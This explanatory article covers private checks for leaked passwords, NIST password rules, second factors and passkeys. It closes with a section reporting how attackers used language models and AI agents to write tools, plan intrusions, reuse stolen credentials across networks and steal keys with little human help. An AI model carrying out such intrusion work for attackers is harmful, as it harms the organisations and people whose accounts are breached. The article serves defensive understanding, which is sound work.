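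Google hashes each leaked username and password together with a deliberately slow function and sorts the hashes into 65,536 groups by their first 16 bits. It then scrambles every hash with a secret number, b. When someone logs in to a site, the browser hashes their username and password the same way, scrambles the hash with its own secret number, a, and sends Google the result and the first 16 bits of the original hash. Google applies b to the scrambled hash and returns it with the whole matching group. The browser then removes a and checks whether the resulting value is in the group.

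The method works because the two secrets can be applied and removed in any order. If H is the hash,

(H^a)^b = H^(ab), and (H^(ab))^(1/a) = H^b

For example, suppose H is 5, a is 3 and b is 2. The browser sends 5^3, or 125. Google squares it and returns 15,625. The browser takes the cube root and gets 25, which is what Google would have stored for a leaked pair with hash 5. With small ordinary numbers like these, either side could easily work out the other's secret. The real protocol uses arithmetic on elliptic curves, where working backwards is believed to be infeasible.

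The browser cannot read the rest of the group because it doesn't know b. Anyone trying to guess another person's leaked password would have to compute a slow hash and send a new request for each guess.

Preserving privacy this way requires a large download for each check. After the researchers merged different forms of the same username, 3.36 billion pairs remained, or about 51,000 per group. At 29 bytes per pair, each check downloads about 1.5 megabytes. The median check took 8.5 seconds, about half of it spent on hashing, but people could keep browsing while it ran. The researchers estimated that serving 500,000 users would cost $85,500 a year, and that halving the number of groups would nearly double the cost.

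### What happened when Google warned people

Google released the check as an extension for its Chrome browser. Between 5 February and 4 March 2019, 667,716 people installed it, and it checked 21.2 million logins on about 747,000 sites. It flagged 316,531 of those logins, or 1.5%.

People changed their password after 26% of the warnings and told the extension to ignore another 26%. For the remaining 48%, they did neither before the study ended. Of the new passwords, 94% scored at least as well on a strength meter as the ones they replaced.

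The results varied by type of site:

| Type of site | Logins flagged | Warnings ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 6.3% | 27.1% |
| Adult | 3.6% | 38.5% |
| News | 1.9% | 20.7% |
| Shopping | 1.2% | 16.4% |
| Email and messaging | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| Finance | 0.3% | 18.6% |
| Government | 0.2% | 16.9% |

People may take more care with a bank password than with one for a streaming service, but the difference could also arise because some banks have stricter password rules or have already reset leaked passwords.

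Google's overall rate of 1.5% is far below Cloudflare's 41%, partly because Cloudflare did not match usernames. Google's figure is also a lower bound, because the extension reported each leaked login only once but counted a safe login every time it was used. The volunteers who installed the extension were probably also more careful than average.

### What the group label reveals

The designers of both services assumed that a group is large enough to hide one password. Li, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, showed that this protects users much less than it seems to. They considered an attacker who runs the checking service or has broken into it, sees a query and knows whose it is. Because people favour some passwords over others, even in a group of a thousand, a few are much more likely than the rest to be the one the user is checking.

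The label lets the attacker discard every guess that belongs to another group. With 1,048,576 groups, ten guesses from the right one can be worth as much as ten million guesses made without the label. In general, with B groups,

success with k guesses and the label ≤ success with k × B guesses and no label

The researchers tested this on leaked data. For people with no earlier leaked password, the attacker's success rates were:

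| Guesses | Without the query | With a Have I Been Pwned label | With Google's original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 32.9% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 49.5% | 33.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 71.1% | 59.7% |

How well a range query hides a password depends on how many likely passwords have hashes that begin with the same few characters, which Li and colleagues measured directly. Hunt defends the query by citing the enormous number of possible hashes that begin with those characters, but almost none of them belong to a password that anyone uses.

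The attack would still be hard to carry out. When a site checks passwords for its users, the service receives queries from the site's computers and cannot directly match them to people. The risk is greater when a browser or password manager sends the query, because the service then sees the user's IP address. The study simulated the attack and does not report a real case. For most people, reusing a leaked password is much more dangerous than checking it.

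Making the groups larger is an inefficient remedy. When the researchers made them 256 times as large as in their Have I Been Pwned test, the attacker still guessed 44% of passwords within 1,000 attempts. The researchers proposed two better remedies.

The first is for services that check passwords alone. It puts common passwords in many groups, so that the label no longer points to them. If pk is the share of people who use the kth most common password, and p(w) the share who use password w, the number of groups that contain w is

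B × p(w) / pk, up to a maximum of B

With k set to 100, the 100 most common passwords appear in every group, and a password half as common as the hundredth appears in half of them. An attacker with up to 100 guesses gained nothing from the label. With 1,000 guesses, the attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 5.8% without the label. Each check needed 558 kilobytes instead of 32 and took a little over twice as long. The protection also depends on the login service limiting attempts. With k set to 10, an attacker with 1,000 guesses found 71% of the passwords, about as many as with the existing range query.

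The second remedy is for services that check username-password pairs. The browser computes the label from the username alone, so the label reveals nothing about the password beyond what the username does. It reveals more about who is asking, however, because Google estimates that only about 60,000 of the world's usernames share each label. The browser must also compute a second slow hash. Google's researchers had reached the same design independently, and the company had adopted it by the time of *Might I Get Pwned* (Pal, Islam and colleagues, 2021). Have I Been Pwned cannot use this method for Pwned Passwords, which has no usernames, and it still instructs sites to send the first five characters of the password's hash.

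### Near-copies of leaked passwords

An exact check misses a password that differs from the leaked one by even one character. In *2 billion email addresses were exposed*, Hunt describes a man who confirmed that two passwords in a newly obtained collection were his. The newer password was the older one with two exclamation marks added.

Pal and colleagues designed a service that also recognises such changes. It stores likely variants of each leaked password beside the original, and returns "match", "similar" or "none". The user's device can also generate variants of the password being checked. Suppose Ben's leaked password is his dog's name followed by a 7, and his current one is the name followed by an 8. If the service and the device each remove the last character, both produce the name alone, and the service returns "similar".

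The researchers simulated an attacker who knew one of a person's leaked passwords and tried altered versions of it:

| Check in use | Passwords guessed in 10 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 10.1% | 16.3% |
| 10 variants, from the service or the device | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| 100 variants, from the service or the device | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 variants from each | 0.6% | 1.4% |

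The last version reduced the attacker's success by 94% at ten attempts and 91% at 1,000. It also flagged 2.9% of password pairs that the attack could not have connected. The simulation assumed that everyone who received a warning switched to a password that passed, so these are the best results such a check could achieve.

With ten password variants, simple generation rules recognised 53% of vulnerable passwords and a neural network recognised 46%. The network did better only with far more variants than a service could conveniently store.

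Checking for near-copies makes the service easier to abuse. Someone could query it repeatedly to discover another person's leaked password, and would learn from a "similar" answer that they were close. In simulations, 1,000 queries recovered 6.6% of passwords from an exact-match service and 17.2% from one that stored 100 variants of each. Removing the 10,000 most common passwords and their variants from the collection lowered the rate for the variant-storing service to 4.9%. Sites can reject those common passwords without querying the service.

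Cloudflare deployed a simpler version that stored eight variants of each leaked password and generated none on the user's device. It used only leaks that were already circulating widely, so an abuser had little to gain. Over a week, it flagged one login attempt as similar to a leaked password for every five it flagged as exact matches. Some of the similar ones were typing mistakes or attacks, so the figure does not show how many more people the check protected.

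### What NIST requires

NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, which replaced a 2017 edition, covers people who log in to government systems, although other organisations also follow it. It requires sites to compare each new password with a blocklist of common, expected or compromised passwords. If the password is on the list, the site must refuse it and explain why.

NIST requires at least 15 characters for a password used on its own and at least eight for one used with a second factor. Sites should accept passwords of 64 characters or more, and must allow password managers. They must not require a mixture of character types. Such rules allow weak passwords like "P@ssw0rd", which has a capital, a digit and a symbol but is one of the first an attacker would try. Sites must not require scheduled password changes, but they must force a change when there is evidence that a password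 has been compromised.

The site has to compare the whole password with the blocklist, not parts of it, so a listed password with an extra character will pass. NIST tries to discourage users from making such small changes by having sites offer guidance on choosing a strong password, especially after they reject one.

NIST also says that very large blocklists add little because sites already limit the number of guesses. This is true for brute force and spraying, which mostly rely on common passwords, but not for credential stuffing. A short blocklist would never include Carla's long random password, but a full collection of leaks would include it once the hiking forum's data was added.

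A site that compares passwords with a blocklist only when they are set or changed, which is all NIST requires, will miss passwords that leak later. If Carla joined the shop before the forum's breach, her password would have passed. The shop stores only a salted hash, which it cannot compare with the leaked passwords by a range query, so it has to check again when she next logs in and types the password.

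### Adoption and remaining gaps

Pwned Passwords began in 2017 with 306 million passwords and now contains billions. Have I Been Pwned reports more than 18 billion requests a month and names 1Password, Bitwarden, GitHub, Mozilla and Okta among the organisations that use the collection. The total was 1.26 billion a month about five years ago, according to Hunt's *Processing 630 Million More Pwned Passwords, Courtesy of the FBI*. These figures count lookups, not people or rejected passwords, and one password manager may look up hundreds of passwords for the same user.

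Police forces supply part of the collection. The FBI has contributed more than a billion passwords found in its investigations, including 630 million in December 2025. Infostealers are another source. *124M Passwords Exposed as Infostealer Malware Hits Millions of Devices* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the service added 124 million passwords from infected devices in June 2026.

No service can flag a leaked password until it has obtained the leak, and criminals may have the data long before that. In 2021, Britain's National Crime Agency sent Have I Been Pwned 225 million passwords that the service did not have. The two passwords Hunt gives as examples were both short and simple, yet neither was in the collection before he processed the new data. Companies can also be slow to admit a breach, and Hunt (2026) argues in *1,000 Data Breaches Later, the Disclosure Lag is Worse Than Ever* that these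 delays have grown.

Even a quick warning helps only if the owner acts on it. At the imaginary shop, 20,000 of the customers on the attacker's list had reused their password. If all of them received a warning and 26% changed the password, as in Google's trial, 14,800 correct passwords would remain, and the attacker would get into 1,480 accounts instead of 2,000. The shop could do much better by refusing leaked passwords and letting customers set new ones only after it had confirmed their identity by some other means.

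## Second factors and passkeys

A second factor is proof of identity beyond the password. When a site requires one, a correct password is not enough to open the account, so it protects people whose password has leaked. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible proofs into things a person knows, has or is. A password is something the person knows, so the second factor is usually something they have, such as a phone.

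If the imaginary shop had also asked for a code from Carla's phone, the attacker with the hiking forum's list could not have logged in with her password alone. Carla would still need to change the password. Most sites ask for the second factor only after a correct password, so the attacker learns from the request that the password works.

### What each kind still allows

A code sent by text message goes to whoever controls the phone number. In SIM swapping, a criminal gains that control by persuading the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. Microsoft lists SIM swapping among the methods of Octo Tempest, which it considers the most sophisticated ransomware group.

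An authenticator app doesn't need the phone network. The app and the site share a secret, and each combines it with the current time to compute a short code, which typically changes every 30 seconds. The site has to keep a usable copy of the secret, so anyone who steals that copy can compute the codes too.

With an approval prompt, the account owner taps a button on their phone to allow the login. Anyone who has the password can trigger a prompt, and a tired or confused owner may approve it. Some apps make this less likely by asking the owner to type a number shown on the login screen.

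In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, a phishing page can defeat all three methods by immediately passing whatever the victim enters to the real site. The site accepts the login and returns a session token, which the attacker keeps. A hardware key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly to a phone, prevents this because its response is valid only for the site address the browser has opened.

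| Second factor | Attacker has only the password | Phishing page that relays the login | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | Stopped | Gets in | SIM swapping |
| App code | Stopped | Gets in | Theft of the shared secret |
| Approval prompt | Stopped unless the owner approves | Gets in if the owner approves | Mistaken approvals |
| Hardware key | Stopped | Stopped | Owners can lose the key and need another way in |

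None of these methods protects a session token that malware steals after the login.

### How a passkey login works

A passkey uses the same method as a modern hardware key, but it replaces the password. When someone sets one up, their device creates a pair of keys for that site alone. It keeps the private key and sends the site the public key. Each login then has five steps:

1. The site sends a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
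2. The browser looks for a passkey made for the site's address.
3. The owner unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, which the device checks without sending it to the site.
4. The device uses the private key to compute a signature, a number that depends on both the challenge and the site's address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key and logs the user in if it is valid.

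RSA, an older signature method, shows the principle with small numbers. Suppose the public key is 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the challenge is 4. The device raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The site raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original challenge, so the signature is valid. If the next challenge is 5, the correct signature is 14, and an eavesdropper who recorded the 16 cannot use it. Anyone could work out the private key from a public key this small, but real keys are far too large for that.

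None of the three password attacks works against a passkey. Spraying fails because people don't choose their private keys, so no key is more popular than another and there is no good first guess. Brute force fails because the best known attack on a common type of passkey takes about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer, or roughly 10^21 years at ten billion steps a second. Credential stuffing fails because Carla's key pair for the forum would differ from her pair for the shop, and a breach at the forum would leak only a public key, which can check signatures but not make them. A phishing page fails too, because the browser finds no passkey for its address.

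Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync between a person's devices through an account with a company such as Apple or Google. Syncing makes a lost phone less of a problem but makes that account more valuable to attackers. According to Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication*, businesses mostly choose passkeys that stay on one device, and consumers mostly choose synced ones.

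### How well second factors work

Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft studied accounts that employers and other institutions provide through the company's login service. They started with accounts that Microsoft had reviewed for suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. Specialists examined the logs of a sample and decided which accounts attackers had compromised.

These reviews covered only a small part of the problem, so the researchers borrowed a method that epidemiologists use for conditions people underreport:

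estimated total = cases found ÷ estimated share of all cases that the reviews found

| Accounts | Compromised accounts found | Share of all cases found (95% range) | Estimated total | Share of accounts compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a second factor | 1,525 | 2.20–3.01% | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without one | 15,195 | 0.18–0.26% | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

In the study, 0.0079% of accounts with a second factor were compromised, compared with 1.0071% of accounts without one, a risk reduction of 99.22%. This reduction is more informative than the study's other headline figure, that over 99.99% of accounts with a second factor stayed secure, because about 99% of accounts without one did too.

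Sampling error makes little difference, since the reduction is about 98.9% even at the least favourable end of each range. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not assign second factors at random. Organisations that require them may have better security in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit. But if organisations first protect the accounts that attackers most want, the figure could understate the benefit. The reviewers may also have missed some attackers who used stolen session tokens, since their activity can look like the owner's.

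A separate test is more relevant to credential stuffing. The researchers examined 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, covering the 30 days before Microsoft discovered each leak. Attackers had definitely tried the leaked password on 7,861 accounts that had a second factor. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks, and about 113 succeeded.

Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases, app codes in 0.99% and approval prompts in 0.97%. The study describes text messages as 40.8% less effective than Microsoft's app, a figure that compares failure rates. Text messages still stopped 98.3% of attacks, against about 99% for the app. The study gives no separate result for hardware keys.

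Second factors are less effective against attackers who make more effort. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which second factors and other login checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of mass phishing and 76% of attacks on chosen individuals.

How many people use a second factor usually matters more than which kind they use. If a share c of the owners of correct leaked passwords have a second factor, and it fails in a share f of attacks, then

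accounts opened = correct passwords × (1 − c + c × f)

The imaginary shop had 20,000 customers whose reused passwords were on the attacker's list. If 90% of them had a second factor that failed 1.44% of the time, the average in the leaked-password test, and the shop had no other defence, the attacker would open about 2,260 accounts. Of those, 2,000 would belong to customers without a second factor. Moving everyone who had a second factor from text messages to an app would protect about 120 more accounts. Raising the share of customers with a second factor from 90% to 91% would protect almost 200 more.

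Microsoft said in October 2025 that multifactor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. Its 2025 report also applies that figure to unauthorised access attempts, the risk of compromise, and cases in which the attacker already has a valid username and password. A figure for all attempts would reveal little about the benefit of multifactor authentication, because if only one attempt in 100 has the right password, checking the password alone blocks 99%. The figure for risk matches the 99.22% in the 2023 study, but the figure for attackers with a valid password is slightly higher than the study's 98.6%.

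### What the 1.5% figure can show

In the spraying attack on 12.2 million accounts, second factors stopped only 1.5% of login attempts, which Microsoft puts down to low adoption.

But the figure would also be low if the attackers rarely had the right password. An account with a second factor counts towards the 1.5% only when the attacker gets the password right, so

1.5% = share of attempts with the correct password × share of those accounts with a second factor

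if second factors hardly ever fail. Microsoft reports neither of the two shares on the right. Adding the 45% with a wrong password still leaves 53.5% of attempts unexplained. These could include nonexistent usernames, disabled accounts and successful logins.

The table shows what different levels of adoption would imply, counting one attempt per account:

| Accounts with a second factor | Attempts with the correct password | Accounts opened |
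|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 0 |
| 41% | 3.7% | About 263,000 |
| 22% | 6.8% | About 649,000 |
| 10% | 15% | About 1.65 million |

The 41% is a measure of adoption from Microsoft's 2024 report, as cited in ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*. The accounts in this attack may have been quite different, since sprayers concentrate on universities and other places with patchy protection.

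Microsoft's explanation is plausible if the attackers were using leaked username and password pairs, which its broad use of "password spraying" allows. If their success rate was similar to the 6.9% that Thomas and colleagues found at Google, only about 22% of the accounts would have had a second factor. But if the attackers were mostly trying common passwords, 1.5% would be a high rate of correct guesses even if every account had a second factor. At Yahoo, 1.08% of users had the most common password. The 1.5% figure therefore can't establish that adoption was low. Microsoft would also have to publish the number of successful logins to show that.

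### Where the protection stops

Many accounts have no second factor because their owners never set one up. If the site lets users set one up at their next login, an attacker with the password may be able to register a device first. Microsoft advises organisations to look for accounts with a valid password but no second factor, enforce enrolment, and disable unused accounts. Attackers entered Microsoft in 2023 through an unused test account that had no second factor.

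Service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs, are harder to protect because nobody is there to answer a second-factor prompt. They often have extensive permissions, and Microsoft reports that attackers are turning to them as employees' accounts become better protected. Help Net Security also identifies them as a common gap. In the next edition of its report, Microsoft (2026) still counts passkeys and phishing-resistant second factors among the best safeguards, and says organisations now have to manage the identities of applications and AI agents as well as people.

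Older login methods, especially for email, may accept only a username and password. If an organisation leaves one switched on, an attacker can use it even when the main login page requires a second factor, as happened at the second university in the study by Islam and colleagues. Some systems also let users mark a computer as trusted and skip the second factor there in future. Jacomme and Kremer included this option in the list of threats for their formal analysis of Google's two-step login and hardware keys, according to *Characteristics and Main Threats about Multi-Factor Authentication* (2022).

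Account recovery can undo the strongest protection. People lose phones and keys, so sites and employers need a way to let them back in. If a help desk resets a login for anyone who sounds convincing on the phone, an attacker can get in by impersonating the account's owner. Microsoft observed ransomware groups increasingly using phone calls and fake technical support to obtain or reset employees' logins.

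An attacker can get into an account after its owner has logged in by stealing a session token or by consent phishing, in which the victim gives a malicious app permission to use the account. The app can keep that access after a password reset, and a passkey does not prevent this.

Such methods make up a tiny share of the attacks that Microsoft counts. Between April and June 2025, adversary-in-the-middle attacks accounted for 0.24% of identity attacks, attacks on the second factor itself for 0.0033%, and consent phishing for 0.0005%. These are shares of attempts, however, and 28% of the breaches that the company's incident responders investigated began with phishing or other social engineering.

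### How many people use passkeys

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind the passkey standard, estimated in May 2026 that 5 billion passkeys were in use. Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025) put the group's October 2025 estimate at about 3 billion, but that covered only consumer accounts. One person can have dozens of passkeys, so neither figure measures how many people use them.

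*The State of Passkeys 2026* (FIDO Alliance, 2026) reports that 75% of 11,000 adults surveyed in ten countries in April 2026 had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. The 2025 figure for at least one account was 69%. Descope, a company that sells login software, reports from the 2026 survey that only 40% had enabled passkeys on most of their accounts. The survey was online and covered people who regularly log in to websites or apps, so adoption among all adults is probably lower.

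The FIDO Alliance also surveyed 1,400 people involved in decisions about employee logins at organisations with at least 500 staff. It found that 68% of the organisations were deploying or testing passkeys for employees.

Adding a passkey does not always remove the password. Biometric Update notes that passwords persist in companies where passkeys are now common, and many consumer sites also keep them as a fallback. If Carla added a passkey at the shop but the shop still accepted her old password without a second factor, the attacker with the forum's list could still log in.

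## How attackers have used language models against accounts

Trying passwords is the easy part of an attack on accounts. Attackers also have to collect leaked passwords, keep their programs working and decide what to do once a login succeeds. Most of the best-documented uses of language models are in this surrounding work, and they involve four tasks:

| Task | Example | What attackers do without a language model |
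|---|---|---|
| Writing and repairing scripts | Fixing a program that collects leaked passwords | Write it themselves, or use someone else's |
| Sorting stolen data | Finding the logins for one type of device in a mass of infostealer data | Search by hand or with an ordinary program |
| Planning | Deciding which system in a victim's network to try next | Rely on experience and published guides |
| Running steps as an agent | Using a stolen key and dealing with errors along the way | Run fixed scripts and step in when they fail |

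The evidence comes largely from companies that investigate attacks or sell AI models. A model's developer can read an attacker's requests but often can't see whether the attack worked. Investigators who find stolen data on an attacker's server may have to guess from the style of a script whether a model wrote it. Companies also tend to publish their most striking cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers the most notable and novel cases the company found, not typical misuse.

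### Amazon's report on 600 firewalls

The most detailed account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and FortiGate firewalls can also let employees connect to the network from outside. Amazon thinks the attacker was one person or a small group, probably after money, and knows of no link to a government-backed group.

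The attacker searched for firewall management pages that were open to the internet and accepted a password without a second factor, then tried commonly reused usernames and passwords on them. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a software flaw in the firewalls. The method is closest to password spraying, with firewalls in place of user accounts. Amazon doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown. It could have been low, since trying 60,000 firewalls would open 600 if 1% of them had a common login.

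Over the 39 days, the attacker got into about 15 firewalls a day, a rate an ordinary script could easily match. There were also fewer victims than firewalls, because some groups of firewalls appeared to belong to one large organisation or to a company that runs networks for others.

The firewalls were valuable mainly for their configuration files, which held employees' passwords in a recoverable form, administrators' credentials and a description of the internal network. The attacker extracted and organised this material using scripts written with AI help, then used the stolen credentials to enter the networks behind the firewalls.

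The attacker broke into the central account systems of several organisations and copied complete credential databases. In at least one case, the password of the most powerful administrator account was either weak or the same as one stored on the firewall. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware groups often do to stop victims from restoring their files. Amazon says this is consistent with preparing a ransomware attack, but does not report that one took place.

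#### What the models did

The attacker used at least two commercial language models. The main one wrote software, planned attacks and helped with daily operations. Its plans listed steps in order of priority, with estimates of how long each would take and how likely it was to work. The attacker used the second model for help moving further into a particular network. Once, they gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network, including working credentials, and asked how to reach systems that their tools could not.

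Amazon also found a large collection of custom scripts in several programming languages. The scripts extracted credentials, managed the search for firewalls, automated connections to victims' networks and displayed the results. An investigator would normally attribute this much custom software to a well-resourced team.

Amazon attributed the software to AI partly because of its style. Comments merely repeated the names of the functions they described, and the author had put more effort into formatting than into reliability. Inexperienced programmers can write like this too, so style alone would be weak evidence. But the attacker's server also held attack plans that a model had written, and Amazon could see how the attacker had used the different AI services.

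#### What the attacker could and could not do

Amazon rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard attack software and automate routine tasks, but could not prepare custom exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), work out why an exploit had failed or find another way in when the usual methods didn't work.

The models did not make up for these weaknesses. Their instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled to adapt them when a network did not match the plan's assumptions. The attacker's notes record repeated failures to exploit software flaws inside the networks. Some systems already had the necessary security updates, others did not accept the connections the attack needed, and others ran versions that the flaw did not affect. In notes on one victim, the attacker concluded that its most important systems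 were "well-protected". The attacker moved on to easier targets after meeting stronger defences. The custom program for exploring networks also failed in unusual conditions.

The attacker was also careless, leaving plans, victims' data and stolen credentials unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, which is why Amazon could describe the operation in such detail. A more careful attacker would have left less evidence, so the best-documented cases may over-represent careless attackers.

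The models probably helped least with the first break-in. Trying common logins on exposed pages is an old method that requires little skill, and nothing in Amazon's report suggests that a model made better guesses. The models seem to have helped more afterwards, when the attacker had to interpret hundreds of configuration files and navigate unfamiliar networks. Amazon concludes that work on this scale would once have required a larger and more skilled team, but it had no similar attacker without AI for comparison.

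Basic precautions would have prevented most of this. Amazon recommends requiring a second factor and taking management pages off the public internet. It also advises organisations whose management page may have been exposed to replace their employees' remote-access passwords, since the attacker may have copied them.

### Collecting and checking leaked logins

A year before Amazon's report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a far more capable attacker, whose success is much less certain. The attacker wanted to break into internet-connected security cameras with leaked usernames and passwords, which Anthropic calls credential stuffing.

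The attacker was already a skilled developer with a working system that drew on commercial collections of leaked data and on private groups that share infostealer data. They used Claude to improve it. Claude rewrote an existing data-collection program to make it easier to maintain, wrote scripts to gather web addresses of possible targets, helped build software to process posts from the infostealer groups, and improved the search features.

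None of these tasks required a language model, and a developer this experienced could probably have done them all without one, though more slowly. Anthropic notes that some of the techniques also have legitimate uses, and that it judged the attacker's intentions from the activity as a whole. The company banned the account but did not confirm that the attacker had accessed any cameras, so the case shows only an attempt to use a model for credential stuffing.

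In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described several separate operations run by people it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it. The case involves confirmed break-ins. Most of the intrusions began with compromised credentials, so the attackers worked hard to find more.

One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented cloud computers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that developers had left in the code. A second program collected stolen access tokens for a code-hosting site. Most of the confirmed breaches linked to this affiliate used credentials from these two sources.

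The affiliates tested what they found before using or selling it. They checked cloud keys in batches, tried credentials on live services, guessed passwords offline and graded the results by resale value. This was much like credential stuffing, but applied to developers' keys as well as passwords. It can be harder to notice than ordinary stuffing because a working key produces a successful login, and a site won't detect that if it counts only failed logins. Like service accounts, these keys usually have no second factor.

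It is unclear how much of the testing Claude did, because the affiliate searched the apps with an existing program made for that purpose, and an ordinary script can check whether a key works. Claude's role after the attackers had a working credential is clearer. They could tell Claude to use it to find valuable data, and Claude would examine the system, write and run scripts, and keep trying until it finished. The attackers may often not have understood the victim's system at all.

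Using language models made some attacks very fast. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of session tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic found no attack among the report's hacking cases that depended on an entirely new technique. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step. The attackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most capable ones.

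The report is inconsistent about how skilled the ShinyHunters affiliates were. Anthropic presents the case as an example of how sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, but introduces it by referring to "advanced threat actors". The affiliates were not consistently careful to hide their work. The French-speaking one exposed a server's address and the credentials for several of their own tools.

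The DFIR Report (2026) examined an exposed server with more than 13,000 files from a large credential theft operation. The operator used two AI assistants every day to fix problems, coordinate tasks and improve the system for collecting stolen data. That system also helped the operator check which access still worked and decide which victims were most valuable.

The security company Rapid7 studied a fraud operation that targeted cryptocurrency owners. The operator checked in bulk which accounts existed on cryptocurrency platforms, then sent emails about fake support cases and followed up with phone calls. Attackers who guess passwords also need to know which accounts exist. Rapid7 lists the account checks separately from the operation's use of AI to develop software, so the checks may not have involved a model.

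### Agents that use passwords themselves

An AI agent can also make the login attempts. In the breach of Mexican government systems that MITRE lists, the attacker told an agent to attempt brute-force logins. The instruction doesn't show that any login succeeded, and an ordinary program could have made the same attempts.

Another group in Anthropic's September 2026 report used an AI assistant to exploit password reuse inside networks. The group was Chinese-speaking, probably based in Changsha, and targeted about 50 organisations. It got into some networks with weak or stolen credentials. The assistant then looked for other computers on the network, gained more access with reused credentials, collected any others it found and moved on to the next computer.

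This resembles credential stuffing on a small scale, between computers in the same organisation instead of between websites. A skilled intruder would previously have done it by hand. Like stuffing, it relies on reused passwords, so it is much less useful to the agent when an organisation uses a different password on each system.

The group's members were not beginners. Two were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The members also took part in these intrusions alongside the agent, and all the targets were organisations in China.

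### Using AI to steal credentials

Other attackers have used AI to steal credentials from systems they had already broken into, often through a software flaw. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts do not prevent this. Attackers can then use the stolen credentials to break into other systems.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to find software flaws, break in, collect credentials and sort through stolen data, largely without human help. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

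The company's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation that the company considers consistent with Midnight Blizzard, the group that broke into Microsoft by password spraying in 2023. This operation relied mainly on phishing. The attackers abused a legitimate sign-in process for cloud email to steal access tokens, so they didn't need to guess passwords. They used AI to set up the phishing sites, run parts of the intrusions and organise the stolen data, and took email records from at least eight organisations.

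#### Google's six-hour campaign

Google's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), published on 8 September, describes a faster theft. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to set up a group of AI agents there. The agents searched for targets and collected credentials. They also fixed problems and switched between internet addresses without a human operator.

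The campaign stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. They belonged to third parties, not to the organisation whose cloud systems the attacker had taken over, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The traffic looked legitimate because it came from that organisation's own addresses.

ITPro reports that the six hours included planning and building the campaign as well as carrying it out, and that attacks this fast and large usually come from bigger groups with more resources. But the attacker had already made the first break-in and prepared instructions for the agents. The total counts stolen credentials, not accounts later accessed with them, so it can't be compared directly with the 501 accounts accessed in the slow attack on a university.

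#### The November 2026 campaign

On 30 November 2026 the security company CloudSEK published *React2Keys*, which describes an even larger theft. The attacker used a known flaw in popular software for building websites that let outsiders run their own code on a server. The campaign ran from 9 to 19 November, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations*. The attacker stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers, and CloudSEK linked the stolen material to more than 400 organisations.

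The evidence for the theft itself is strong, because CloudSEK got access to the attacker's own systems and recovered a 1.9-million-line record of stolen data and more than 900,000 files of attack software. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports that the researchers saw no focus on any particular industry or region, which suggests that the attacker took whatever was vulnerable.

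These were mostly credentials that programs use, such as cloud keys, database passwords and keys for payment services. They are little use for stuffing a shop's customer accounts, but an attacker can often use them directly, and some give access to far more than one person's account. Arghire (2026) reports in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* that the attacker had also checked and stored the valuable ones. The victims therefore have to replace every exposed key as well as fix the flaw. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* that some of the keys were for AI services and that the victims themselves paid for most of the campaign.

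AI's share of the work is less certain than the size of the theft. CloudSEK calls the campaign AI-powered and fully automated, and Faisal credits AI with much of the work, but attackers can automate a campaign without AI. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, describes another campaign that used automated scripts to collect credentials from websites' servers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, that campaign used the same flaw and compromised at least 766 servers, and once the attackers had identified a target, they could take the credentials without any manual work.

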